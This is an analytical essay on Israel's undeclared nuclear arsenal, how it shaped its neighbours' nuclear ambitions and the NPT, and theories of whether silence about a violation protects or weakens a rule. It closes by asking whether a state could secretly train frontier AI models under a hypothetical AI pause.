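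Etel Solingen, an American political scientist, argues in *Nuclear Logics* (2007) that leaders who depend on foreign trade and investment tend not to pursue nuclear weapons. Sadat, who opened Egypt's economy in 1974, fits her argument well. Her argument explains less about Nasser, whose nuclear effort had faltered before Sadat took office.

The best evidence that opacity helped is how Egyptian leaders worded their threats. Sadat said in 1974 that Egypt would find a way to get nuclear weapons if Israel introduced them, and since Israel announced nothing, nobody could demand that he act. The Arab League attached a similar condition to its threat to leave the NPT. But Egypt could not have made a weapon quickly, and an attempt would have ended American aid and probably the peace with Israel. Opacity made Egypt's restraint less humiliating, but Egypt would probably have held back without it.

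### Iraq's bomb as a shield for a conventional war

Historians know more about Iraq's motives than about any other Arab state's, because in 2003 American forces captured recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings. *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb* (Hal Brands and David Palkki, 2011) draws on these recordings. In the late 1970s Saddam told his officials that the Arabs could not win back land from Israel by conventional war while Israel could threaten them with an atomic bomb. He wanted an Iraqi bomb to deter Israel from using its own, so that the Arabs could fight a long conventional war.

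The recordings of Saddam support the critics better than anything else in the record. He was responding to Israel's nuclear weapons in particular, and his argument depended on them. Israel's refusal to acknowledge the weapons did not help, because he assumed they existed. But he was also planning to attack Israel, so the recordings support its claim that it needed a deterrent.

Iran later became at least as important to Saddam as Israel. Iraq invaded Iran in 1980 and fought it for eight years. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for banned weapons after the 2003 invasion, concluded that Iran was Saddam's main reason for wanting them, and balancing Israel and gaining status among Arabs came second. The group drew heavily on interviews with prisoners, including Saddam, who had reason to present themselves to Americans as Iran's enemies. Its conclusion also covered chemical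 and biological weapons, which Iraq had used or developed mainly with Iran in mind.

### Libya and Syria

Muammar Gaddafi reportedly tried to buy a bomb from China soon after he took power in 1969, and he spoke of an Arab bomb as the answer to Israel's. Libya made no serious purchases until the 1990s, when it began buying centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to separate its isotopes, from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. By then the United States, which had bombed Libya in 1986, was a more immediate danger to it than Israel.

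In December 2003 Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear programme after secret talks with Britain and the United States, hoping mainly to end the country's isolation. Israel's arsenal had not changed, so it cannot have been a decisive reason to continue. Gaddafi was also not giving up very much, since most of the centrifuges were still in crates.

Syria's motives are the least documented. Bashar al-Assad's government denied that the building Israel destroyed near Deir ez-Zor in 2007 was a reactor, and it never gave a credible account of the site. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that the building was very likely a reactor, and American intelligence officials said North Korea had helped build it. Analysts usually name Israel as the main motive, because Israel had held the Golan Heights since 1967 and its air force was far superior to Syria's. But Syria's weaker air force would have been a reason to want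 a bomb even if Israel had no nuclear weapons.

### Iran's changing reasons

Iran's nuclear programme began under the Shah, who was on good terms with Israel. His successors revived it in the 1980s, during a war in which Iraq was killing Iranian soldiers with chemical weapons. American intelligence agencies judged in 2007 that Iran had run an organised weapons programme until the autumn of 2003 and then stopped it. The IAEA reached a similar conclusion in 2015, although it found some activities had continued until 2009.

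Iran stopped its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, a few months after American troops overthrew Saddam Hussein. The end of the Iraqi threat would explain this, as would fear that the United States might invade Iran next. Israel's arsenal does not explain it, because nothing about the arsenal changed that year.

Israel has become a much larger part of Iran's reasoning since then, mainly because of its non-nuclear actions. It almost certainly killed several Iranian nuclear scientists, and it helped the United States sabotage Iranian centrifuges with a computer virus. Israel and Iran later went to war openly. If Iran now wants a bomb, it would mostly be to stop conventional bombing by Israel and the United States. Iranian diplomats usually bring up Israel's nuclear weapons to show that the treaty's rules are applied unequally.

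### Attacks on rival programmes

Israel's practice of attacking rival programmes began on 7 June 1981, when its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started up. Iraq had been formally at war with Israel since 1948. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Israel would not let an enemy develop weapons of mass destruction against it, a policy since known as the Begin doctrine. He argued that bombing the reactor once it was running would have spread radiation over Baghdad.

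The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack in Resolution 487. The United States voted in favour after making sure the text contained no sanctions. The resolution also called on Israel to put its own nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards, so the Council connected the attack with the exception before critics did.

| Target | Attackers | Inspection status | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
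| Osirak, Iraq, 1981 | Israel | Under safeguards | Iraq expanded a secret enrichment effort |
| Near Deir ez-Zor, Syria, 2007 | Israel | Never declared | Syria is not known to have rebuilt |
| Natanz, Fordow, Isfahan and others, Iran, June 2025 | Israel, then the United States | Under safeguards | Iran kept inspectors out of the bombed sites |
| Natanz and others, Iran, from February 2026 | Israel and the United States | Under safeguards on paper, with no access for inspectors | The war is unresolved |

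Scholars disagree most about Osirak. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq had drifted towards a weapons option without committing itself before Israel bombed the reactor, and that the bombing led Saddam to order a determined secret programme. Saddam's earlier remarks show that he already wanted a bomb, and losing the reactor closed the plutonium route. But Iraq then spent a decade enriching uranium in secret, until defeat in 1991 and the inspections that followed ended the work. The bombing delayed Iraq's programme somewhat and probably made it larger.

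Syria is the strongest example for defenders of the exception. President George W. Bush preferred diplomacy and refused to bomb the country's reactor, so Israel bombed it alone. Syria is not known to have built another, and by 2014 the armed group Islamic State controlled much of the surrounding province. Israel did not acknowledge the raid until 2018, partly so that President Bashar al-Assad would not feel forced to retaliate. Assad said that Israel had hit an unused military building. It suited both governments not to describe what had happened, much as it suits the United States and Israel not to discuss Dimona.

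Defenders of Israel's June 2025 attack on Iran point to Iran's own conduct. On 12 June the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations by failing since 2019 to explain undeclared material and activities. Israel attacked the next day, saying that Iran was moving towards a weapon. Iran had a large stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which has little civilian use. But in March, American intelligence agencies had told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. The United States joined the attack on 22 June, striking three sites.

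Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, had reported Iran's failures himself, but he told the board that any armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities violates the UN Charter, international law and the agency's statute. He repeated this in his report of 13 November 2026, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published in Persian.

### Why critics count the attacks as part of the price

Critics object that Israel is outside the treaty, while most of the facilities it attacked belonged to members under inspection. The NPT offers members security against their neighbours' bombs in return for giving up their own. Iraq and Iran had accepted inspectors when Israel bombed them in 1981 and 2025, the second time with US help. Flatoff and Kimball report that Iran made this complaint at the 2026 review conference. On this view, tolerating Israel's secret arsenal also means tolerating the force it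 uses to remain the only nuclear power in the region.

However, treaty members have attacked nuclear sites too, including the United States, a founder of the treaty. Iranian aircraft damaged Osirak in September 1980, before Israel did, and Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished power station at Bushehr during the war that followed. Without nuclear weapons, Israel would have had even more reason to fear an Iraqi bomb, and it would still have had the aircraft to destroy Osirak. The exception therefore did not cause the attacks in any simple way.

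The exception made efforts to stop other nuclear programmes in the region harder to defend as enforcement. A state that had accepted the non-proliferation rule could claim to be upholding it, but Israel was stopping others from getting what it already had. Israel and the United States can answer that the rule was never their only justification, because Iran had called for Israel's destruction and supplied weapons to groups that attacked it, whereas Israel has not threatened to eliminate any state. That difference is real, but the treaty makes no exception for it.

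### Where the war with Iran stands

Israel and the United States attacked Iran together on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day. His son Mojtaba succeeded him. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at American bases in the region, and declared that it controlled the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for most Gulf oil. A ceasefire in April led to a memorandum, signed on 18 June, that gave the United States and Iran 60 days to reach a final agreement. According to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026), the draft required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium in exchange for a sanctions waiver. By July the two countries were exchanging strikes again, and the 60 days ran out on 17 August without a settlement, as Xinhua's *Timeline* (2026) records.

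In early December the United States was blockading Iranian ports and Iran was still attacking ships. CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* quotes Mohsen Rezaei, Iran's top security official, as saying the strait would stay closed until the United States met seven conditions in full. Trump said new Israeli strikes would "make sense" once Israel had a new government. On 4 December he again defended the war as a way to destroy Iran's ability to enrich uranium. *Tổng thống Iran kêu gọi Mỹ tiến hành vòng đàm phán mới*, in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, reports that Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said the same day that he was open to talks, though Iran had been attacked three times while negotiating.

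Iran and the United States disagree about the order of steps, as Israel and Egypt do over the weapons-free zone. Iran wants the blockade lifted and its frozen money released before it discusses its nuclear programme, while the United States wants verifiable nuclear commitments from the start.

Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) states that the 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged every Iranian enrichment plant except one at Isfahan, which inspectors have never seen. But the IAEA has lost track of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The agency assumes that about 42 kilograms of such material, enriched further, is enough for one bomb, so the missing stock could in theory supply ten. Grossi's report states that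 inspectors cannot check whether Iran has diverted any of it, but does not claim that Iran has done so.

European officials quoted in Khaleej Times' *Washington, Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (2026) believe much of the uranium is probably inside Pickaxe Mountain, a fortified site near Natanz. One of them argued that Iran now had "every incentive" to pursue a secret programme. Braut-Hegghammer thinks Iraq did this, though no published evidence shows that Iran has decided to. Supporters of the war can reply that Iran was closer to a bomb when it had working centrifuges than it is now, with its uranium buried and its plants ruined. They are probably right about the next year or two, but the longer term is harder to judge while inspectors have no access.

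### Iran's place in the treaty

Iran is still a member of the NPT. Zee News' *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?* reported that its foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, said in October that Iran would meet its obligations for as long as it stayed, and that officials and experts were seriously considering withdrawal. Iran is not meeting those obligations. During the June 2025 war, 221 of the 223 members of parliament present voted to suspend cooperation with the IAEA. Grossi maintains that an NPT member cannot suspend its safeguards agreement. Iran has said that inspectors may not return during the war.

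Members of Iran's parliament have registered at least ten bills to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. One of them, Nasrollah Pejmanfar, told the chamber that membership had achieved nothing and given Iran's enemies a way in, according to Al-Manar. Another, Hassan Qashqavi, asked in November whether the treaty was meant for wartime, "when the United States attacks nuclear facilities", or for peacetime. La Nouvelle Tribune's *L'Iran dit n'avoir « plus rien à discuter » avec les États-Unis* (2026) quotes him and notes that he speaks for a parliamentary committee, not the government. The bills are closer to a standing threat than to a decision, since the committee's chairman, Ebrahim Azizi, has said that parliament will pass a withdrawal bill quickly once the state decides, according to Vestnik Kavkaza's *Iran ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*.

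Withdrawing from the NPT takes three months' notice and would end Iran's safeguards agreement. It would also give Israel and the United States a new reason to attack, and would embarrass Russia and China, whose support Iran needs. By staying in the treaty and keeping inspectors out, Iran avoids these consequences and gives up little. Iran still officially says it does not want nuclear weapons. UA.News' *Iran registers 10 proposals to withdraw from NPT* notes that Pezeshkian has justified this position by citing Khamenei's religious decree against them, but Khamenei is dead and his successor could change the policy. If Iran left the treaty and refused to say what it was building, its position would resemble Israel's in the late 1960s, except that it would have no patron able to protect it from attack.

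### Saudi Arabia and the agreement before Congress

Saudi Arabia has lived with Israel's nuclear weapons for more than half a century without any known attempt to match them. Its leaders link their interest in the bomb to Iran. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman promised in 2018 to match an Iranian bomb, and an American intelligence assessment of September 2026 concluded that Riyadh had not ruled out nuclear weapons, according to the Cato Institute's *Three Problems with the US-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026).

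The United States and Saudi Arabia signed a 30-year civil nuclear agreement on 22 July 2026. It would let American companies build power reactors in the kingdom and could also allow enrichment there, first to below 5 per cent and possibly, after further approval, to 20 per cent. Power reactors mostly use uranium enriched to 3 to 5 per cent. Enriching natural uranium to 20 per cent takes roughly nine-tenths of the work needed to reach weapons grade, so a country with a stock at that level could reach weapons grade quickly. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) explains that enrichment would first depend on a two-year joint study of whether it makes commercial sense. The agreement does not require the additional protocol, and its inspection arrangements cover only facilities built under it.

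The US-Saudi civilian nuclear agreement takes effect after 14 December unless both houses of Congress vote against it, and Trump could veto such a vote. Opponents in the Senate expected to force a vote in early December but had little chance of winning. The Straits Times' *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* quotes the bid's sponsors calling the agreement "a starting gun for a nuclear arms race". In *The Times of Israel's Trump’s Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces US Senate vote amid Republican concerns*, Republican senator John Kennedy asks why Washington would try to stop one Middle Eastern country from getting a weapon and "do something to encourage another one".

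The Saudi agreement could also affect the United Arab Emirates, which gave up enrichment in its own 2009 agreement with Washington. In that agreement, Washington promised the UAE terms no worse than those of any other Middle Eastern state without nuclear weapons, so the UAE could now ask for what the Saudis have obtained.

Israel's arsenal hardly features in any of this. Trump insists that Saudi Arabia must establish relations with Israel before the agreement becomes final, though the text contains no such condition. In return for recognising Israel, Riyadh publicly asks for an irreversible path to a Palestinian state and makes no demand about Dimona.

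Israel's use of force has had a more visible effect. Saudi Arabia signed its defence pact with Pakistan in September 2025, eight days after Israeli aircraft bombed Hamas officials in the capital of Qatar, an American ally. They had been negotiating for much longer, so the raid may only have hurried the signature. According to the media roundup *AVDD Strait of Hormuz SITREP*, Pakistan's first known deployment under the later version of the pact, which also includes Turkey, was in response to missiles from the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement in Yemen.

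### What six cases cannot settle

Testing whether opacity helped would mean comparing the Middle East with a region in which Israel had announced its bomb, while testing whether the bomb drove others to seek their own would require a region in which Israel had none. Nobody can observe either region. Both claims could be true, if silence calmed Egypt while the weapons themselves alarmed Saddam.

Six cases are too few to separate motives that usually came together. From 1967 onwards, Israel defeated Arab armies, occupied Arab land and had nuclear weapons, so an Arab leader had several reasons to fear it. Jordan and Lebanon, which border Israel and fought it, never tried to build a bomb, but they were too small and poor to do so easily. The evidence is also uneven, because historians have recordings of the leader speaking in private only for Iraq. For the other countries, they rely largely on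 public statements, and Arab and Iranian leaders had good reason to blame Israel in public whatever their real motives.

New evidence may still appear for Syria, where Assad's government fell in December 2024. In 2025 IAEA inspectors reported finding processed uranium at a site connected with the destroyed reactor. Any surviving records of why Assad built the reactor would be the first direct evidence of whether he was responding to Israel's nuclear weapons or its air force.

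## Why silence about a violation might protect a rule or weaken it

Six cases from one region cannot show whether Israel's silence restrained its neighbours or provoked them. More generally, some political scientists argue that hiding a violation can keep others from copying it, while some international lawyers argue that an unequal exception makes a rule look unfair, so that states feel less obliged to obey it.

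### How publicity can spread violations

Exposing violations can strengthen a rule. A government that expects others to catch it cheating has more reason to comply, and one that trusts the monitoring has less reason to fear that its rivals are cheating in secret. In *The Spotlight’s Harsh Glare* (2018), the political scientists Carnegie and Carson accept that exposure often has this effect, but they describe two ways it can weaken a rule instead.

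One way silence may protect a rule is by preventing pessimism about how many others comply. A government may comply partly because it expects disgrace for breaking the rule, and it will expect less disgrace if it learns that many others are breaking it. The idea comes from sociology, where Wilbert Moore and Melvin Tumin wrote in 1949 that a system of norms "may suffer more from knowledge of violations than from the violations themselves". Research on tax compliance supports it, since people who underestimate how many others cheat have more reason to keep paying.

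The other is threat. A government that learns a rival has a forbidden weapon may want one for protection. Threat mainly affects neighbours and enemies, while pessimism can also affect distant governments.

Carnegie and Carson model both effects as a game with three players. State A may break the rule, state B may follow it, and an enforcer knows what A has done. The enforcer can publish its evidence or withhold it. If it withholds it, B knows only that nobody has announced a violation, and must guess how likely a hidden one is. The enforcer does best to stay silent only when A would not back down under pressure and B would break the rule if it were certain of A's violation but not if it only suspected one. In all other cases it publishes, because exposure will either bring A back into line or do little harm.

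### Thirteen secret programmes

Carnegie and Carson tested this on states that pursued nuclear weapons secretly after 1967 and had not yet tested or announced one. They left out Iran because its case was unresolved, Syria because the United States knew no more than others did, and Yugoslavia because key American documents remain classified. For the other 13, they used mainly declassified documents to judge what American officials expected.

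| What American officials expected | Programmes | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| The state would probably back down | South Korea, Taiwan, North Korea, Libya, Algeria, Iraq after 1990 | Publicised it |
| It would not back down, but few others would react | Argentina, Brazil | Publicised it |
| It would not back down, and others might well react | Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Iraq before 1990 | Hid it |

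In 1975 American officials discovered South Korea's programme and feared that North Korea and Japan would respond. But South Korea depended on the United States for its defence, trade and loans, so the officials expected it to yield to pressure. They quietly warned possible suppliers and leaked the story to newspapers, and by December 1976 South Korea had suspended the programme. Brazil was harder to pressure, but only Argentina seemed likely to copy it, and officials did not consider the two countries real enemies.

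The best evidence of pessimism in Israel's case is a State Department memo of February 1969. Its drafter warned that a known Israeli bomb would make other capable countries more likely to want their own and less likely to sign the NPT. In July 1970 *The New York Times* reported that officials were especially worried about India, Japan and Sweden, none of which had reason to fear an Israeli attack. Kissinger's view that public knowledge was almost as dangerous as possession is weaker support, because he most feared a Soviet nuclear guarantee to the Arab states. The NPT allows such guarantees, and the United States gives them to its own allies.

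The theory fits all 13 cases, though Carnegie and Carson concede that Pakistan's has other explanations too. They argue that alliances alone do not explain which programmes Washington hid, since neither India nor Iraq was an ally. NPT membership does not explain it either, since the United States hid the programme of Iraq, a member, and exposed those of Argentina, Brazil and Algeria before they had joined.

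The documents show what officials expected, not whether they were right. Some officials may have written about the spread of weapons to justify a silence they wanted for other reasons. Nixon had little enthusiasm for the treaty when he took office, so he is an odd example of an enforcer who hides a violation to protect the treaty. Carnegie and Carson reply that his support grew later.

A bigger difficulty in applying the theory to Israel today is that silence has to leave other governments unsure about its arsenal. Only ten months after Nixon met Meir, the 1970 article reported that Washington assumed Israel had the bomb or its parts. Since Vanunu's photographs appeared in 1986, few governments can have seriously doubted that Israel has the bomb. Carnegie and Carson themselves note that publicity makes little difference where states already assume that others break the rule.

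Silence could still protect the treaty in another way. Kroenig argues that an official statement would oblige other governments to respond. It would also show them that the treaty's strongest supporter openly accepts a nuclear power outside the permitted five. This argument is plausible, but the 13 cases mostly test the control of information rather than the effects of official acknowledgement.

Carnegie and Carson also warn that once members know an enforcer sometimes hides violations, hearing of none no longer reassures them, and one of them might arm against a programme that does not exist. The enforcer cannot credibly promise to reveal everything, because it will be tempted to stay silent whenever it finds a violation it cannot reverse. An international inspectorate has less freedom to stay silent. Carnegie and Carson think governments may have strengthened the IAEA after 1991 partly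 because they had learned that Washington concealed Iraq's programme in the 1980s.

### When like cases get different treatment

The opposing theory starts from the fact that international law has few means of compulsion. Thomas Franck, who taught international law at New York University, opened *Legitimacy in the International System* (1988) by remarking that it is surprising that nations ever obey it. His explanation was that states comply more willingly the more legitimate a rule seems. His *Fairness in International Law and Institutions* (1995) defines legitimacy as the quality that leads people to believe a rule is fair because officials made and applied it by the right process.

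Franck lists four signs of a legitimate rule: its meaning is clear, it carries symbols of authority such as age or ceremony, it is coherent, and it conforms to the wider system's rules for making rules. Coherence matters most in Israel's case. A coherent rule treats like cases alike and rests on principles that apply elsewhere in the law. Franck's example of an incoherent rule is a plan to forgive the debts of poor countries whose names begin with the letters A to M. Nobody uses the alphabet to decide who deserves relief, so the plan would seem arbitrary even to the countries it helped.

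A rule can treat countries differently and still be coherent if the differences rest on a general principle. World trade rules require each member to offer all the others the same terms, but they let rich countries give better terms to poor ones. The American political scientist Nina Tannenwald applies the same reasoning to the NPT in *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2013). She argues that members could accept five nuclear powers because the five had promised to disarm, which made the inequality temporary. She thinks the treaty is losing legitimacy because that promise looks less and less serious.

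No agreed principle justifies Israel's exception, and opacity makes it hard to offer one. American officials cannot explain why Israel may keep nuclear weapons while they decline to say that it has them. They might have a respectable argument, such as the threats to Israel's existence, but other governments cannot weigh it unless the officials make it publicly.

Silence also exposes a government to the charge of hypocrisy. A government that openly opposed nuclear weapons only in hostile hands would be treating states unequally, but it would not be hypocritical. American officials have instead called for every state to join the NPT while shielding Israel, which has not joined. Tannenwald quotes Egypt's ambassador Hisham Badr, who said in 2013 that Middle Eastern states felt "tricked into giving concessions for promises that never materialized". Scott (2008), in *The problem of unequal treaties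 in contemporary international law*, argues more broadly that powerful states have gone back on the political bargains behind five major treaty regimes, including the NPT.

Openness does not necessarily remove the resentment. In 2005 the United States agreed to sell civil nuclear technology to India, another nuclear-armed holdout, and in 2008 the main supplier countries waived their rules to allow it. The exception was public, and its supporters argued that it would bring more Indian reactors under inspection. Pakistan asked for the same treatment and did not get it. It then blocked talks on a treaty to stop producing plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons, citing the waiver. The open exception led a rival to demand equal terms, as Carnegie and Carson's theory would suggest, and the unequal treatment made that rival less cooperative, as Franck's would.

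Conservative critics of arms control doubt that any of this affects behaviour. They say that governments base decisions about nuclear weapons on security and use complaints about fairness as an excuse. Tannenwald answers that many complaints come from states that want no such weapons. That is good evidence that the complaints are sincere, but they may still not affect behaviour. She argues that such complaints do lead states to refuse further obligations, such as stricter inspections, though she grants that security and economic interests may contribute.

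### A state that never signed

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, so Israel, which never joined the NPT, did not violate it by building nuclear weapons. Iran promised under the treaty not to acquire them and accepted inspectors. On a strict reading, the two cases are different, and Iran's complaint about a double standard loses much of its legal force.

India and Pakistan are closer comparisons because, like Israel, they never signed the treaty. The United States imposed sanctions on both after they tested in 1998, but it had cut off aid to Pakistan years earlier, so the fact that Israel has never openly tested can't by itself explain the difference in treatment. Friendship would fit the American record best, but few other treaty members would accept it as a reason.

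The treaty restrains the United States in its dealings with Israel. Article I forbids the five nuclear powers from assisting or encouraging any non-nuclear-weapon state to make nuclear weapons, and Israel is in that category under the treaty's 1967 cut-off. Saying nothing about an arsenal probably falls short of encouraging it. Egypt can also cite the 1995 resolution. Critics therefore have a stronger political case against Washington than a legal one against Israel.

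Israel's position outside the treaty partly weakens the protective theory too. The threat mechanism still applies, because a bomb frightens the neighbours whether or not its owner signed the treaty. The pessimism mechanism should be weaker, since an outsider's bomb does not show that members are breaking their promises. Carnegie and Carson include non-members because governments have treated the ban on new arsenals as universal since 1967, and because American officials believed that outsiders' programmes would affect the treaty's survival.

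An outsider's success can also make membership look like a bad deal. Tannenwald writes that the treatment of Israel and India suggests staying outside the treaty has benefits. But almost every state has already joined, so a government that wanted those benefits would have to withdraw. It would then look like North Korea, which joined the treaty and then left, rather than like Israel.

### An illustration with ten members

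An invented example shows how both theories could be right about the same treaty. The treaty has ten members and one holdout. Each member leaves when the number of acknowledged exceptions reaches its threshold, and then becomes another acknowledged exception. The thresholds are 1, 2, 3, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. The American sociologist Mark Granovetter used such thresholds in 1978 to explain why one riot spreads and another stops early. Carnegie and Carson exclude such chain reactions from their model by assuming that a state's willingness to comply does not depend on how many others comply.

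If everyone stays silent about the holdout, there are no acknowledged exceptions. Nobody leaves, because even the members most ready to leave would do so only after one exception is acknowledged. If the holdout is acknowledged at the start, the count begins at one and members leave one after another.

| Acknowledged exceptions | Original thresholds | After resentment lowers one 5 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
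| 1 | The member with threshold 1 leaves | The same |
| 2 | The member with threshold 2 leaves | The same |
| 3 | The member with threshold 3 leaves | The same |
| 4 | Nobody leaves | The member whose threshold fell to 4 leaves |
| 5 | Never reached | The member with threshold 5 leaves |
| 6 to 10 | Never reached | The last five leave one after another |
| Total departures | 3 | 10 |

With the original thresholds, the departures stop because no member has a threshold of 4. In the last column, the silence has lasted for years, and one member, resenting the unequal treatment, has lowered its threshold from 5 to 4. This makes no difference while the silence lasts, because the count is still zero. But when somebody acknowledges the holdout, the gap at 4 is gone and all ten members leave.

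Suppose a treaty has ten members and would lose three if the holdout were acknowledged at once. Staying silent would lose none if the silence never ended, but all ten if it ended after resentment had built up. Silence would then lose fewer members on average only if the chance of such an ending were below 30 per cent.

The result depends heavily on which number the resentment lowers. If it lowered the 9 to 8 instead, only three members would leave. The example also assumes that members react only to what someone has acknowledged, whereas real governments react to what they know. It assumes that acknowledgement causes no resentment of its own, and that nobody offers a justification that might make members more patient.

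The model also omits the penalties for leaving and the difference between a nearby enemy's bomb and a distant state's. Its members can only stay or leave, whereas a dissatisfied NPT member usually stays but refuses to do anything more.

### The treaty's record

Each theory implies something about how the NPT should have fared during more than half a century of silence.

| | If silence protects the treaty | If the exception corrodes it | What happened |
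|---|---|---|---|
| Exits | Few | More, perhaps after a long delay | One, announced by North Korea in 2003 |
| New nuclear-armed states | Few, mostly reacting to rivals' known programmes | More, including members who claim the same exception | India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea; only North Korea had been a member |
| Stricter safeguards | Acceptance, unless members suspect hidden violations | Refusals that cite Israel | More than 140 states accept the additional protocol; Egypt refuses |
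| Review conferences | Little open dispute about Israel | Repeated disputes | Four of six since 1995 had no final document, one mainly because of Israel |

The membership record fits better with the theory that silence protects a rule. The treaty had about 180 members in 1995 and has about 190 now, and no Arab state has left. Knowledge of the arsenal did not discourage membership either. Saudi Arabia joined in 1988, two years after Vanunu's photographs appeared, though under American pressure after buying Chinese missiles. This counts against the idea that silence worked by keeping governments ignorant, and is consistent with the idea that they cared about official acknowledgement.

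Fewer states have acquired nuclear weapons than President Kennedy feared in 1963, when he spoke of 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. None of the four that followed Israel seems to have been copying it. Pakistan was responding to India, and tested 17 days after India did in May 1998, which fits the threat argument. The pessimism argument fits less well, because Brazil joined the treaty that September even though two countries had just openly defied the norm. Its government had decided to join before the tests, but they did not change its mind. Carnegie and Carson could reply that a norm is most fragile when it is young, and this one was thirty years old.

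The best evidence that silence has weakened the rule comes from safeguards. Egypt refuses the additional protocol, and Tannenwald reports that non-aligned states resisted stronger inspection measures at the 2010 review conference because these would fall mainly on states without nuclear weapons. But Jordan, which borders Israel, brought the protocol into force in 1998, and Kuwait, Libya, the United Arab Emirates and Iraq later did the same, though Libya and Iraq had strong reasons to satisfy Washington by then. Brazil also refuses the protocol, but it has naval enrichment technology to protect, and its complaint about disarmament has little to do with Israel.

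The review conferences are evidence against the theory that silence protects the rule, at least in its simplest form. Silence was supposed to keep Israel's arsenal from becoming an issue between governments, yet Arab states have raised it at the conferences for decades. Opacity has let American officials avoid discussing warheads, but they still face the argument over whether Israel should join the treaty.

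Withdrawals from the NPT are the hardest evidence to interpret, because the theory that silence weakens the treaty gives no date by which resentment should drive members out. After any decade without a withdrawal, its supporters can say that the damage is still building up, which makes the theory hard to refute. Iran's withdrawal bills do not resolve the question either, since Iran's main complaint is that two countries bombed it. Pretorius and Sauer ask when it would be legitimate to abandon the NPT, but they start from the treaty's failure to deliver disarmament, which would remain even if Israel gave up its weapons.

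Membership is also a poor measure of legitimacy. Thomas (2013), a law paper from the London School of Economics, distinguishes legitimacy from coercion, self-interest and habit. A government that thinks the NPT is unfair may stay in because it fears sanctions, wants reactors, or has never seriously considered leaving. From the outside, its membership looks the same as that of a government that thinks the treaty is just.

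Official acknowledgement of Israel's arsenal would provide a better test. If states left the treaty soon afterwards, that would support the theory that silence protects it, while new acceptances of the additional protocol, especially by Egypt, would suggest that the silence had been part of the grievance. Without such an event, historians would need Egyptian records of the decision against the protocol to see whether Israel mattered as much to officials in private as it does in their speeches.

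## Whether an AI holdout could stay undeclared

The argument over whether silence protects a rule would apply to AI only if a state could train models forbidden by a treaty without ever admitting it. Such a treaty would be an AI pause, which would halt or cap the training of frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time. No such agreement exists, and the limits governments and companies discussed in 2026 are much weaker.

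### Where limits on training stand

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately slow the whole field. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Two months later, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up.

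WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes Amodei's second essay, of 30 November, in which he called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In the same essay, he announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. He also asked for laws to block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety.

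The American government has so far preferred voluntary measures. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have signed a White House accord from September. On 3 December officials and the companies set dates for carrying it out, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to hire an outside auditor by the end of the year and have minimum internal controls by the end of January. None of these commitments limits the size of the models a company may train.

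The United States and China also agreed in September to hold talks on AI and to open a channel for warning each other of incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which differ mainly in that Washington writes "Super Intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI". Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. Trump said the same day that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

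A government that can reject a rule openly with few consequences has no reason to hide its refusal. Opacity became useful to Israel when the NPT meant that any state with a new arsenal would have to justify it, as would its allies. An AI holdout would therefore have reason to stay undeclared only if most leading states had joined a pause that made open refusal damaging.

### A public act to refrain from

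Israel keeps its side of the 1969 understanding by neither testing a nuclear weapon nor declaring that it has one. For an AI developer, the closest equivalent to a test is releasing a model, which lets outsiders measure what it can do, and the closest equivalent to a declaration is announcing one. Companies already hold back finished models. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post critical of Anthropic, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

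AI developers who withhold a model give up much less knowledge than bomb designers who forgo a test. Israeli engineers could not reproduce a nuclear explosion in a laboratory, but AI developers can try a finished model on almost any task in their own offices. They mostly lose customers, which is a serious loss for a company but a small one for a tax-funded government programme.

A pause would ban training, however, which comes before release, so a treaty that monitored only releases would miss it. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for its next model or will see the day training begins. ChinaTalk's December analysis, *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, notes that laboratories keep building more capable models while they delay releases.

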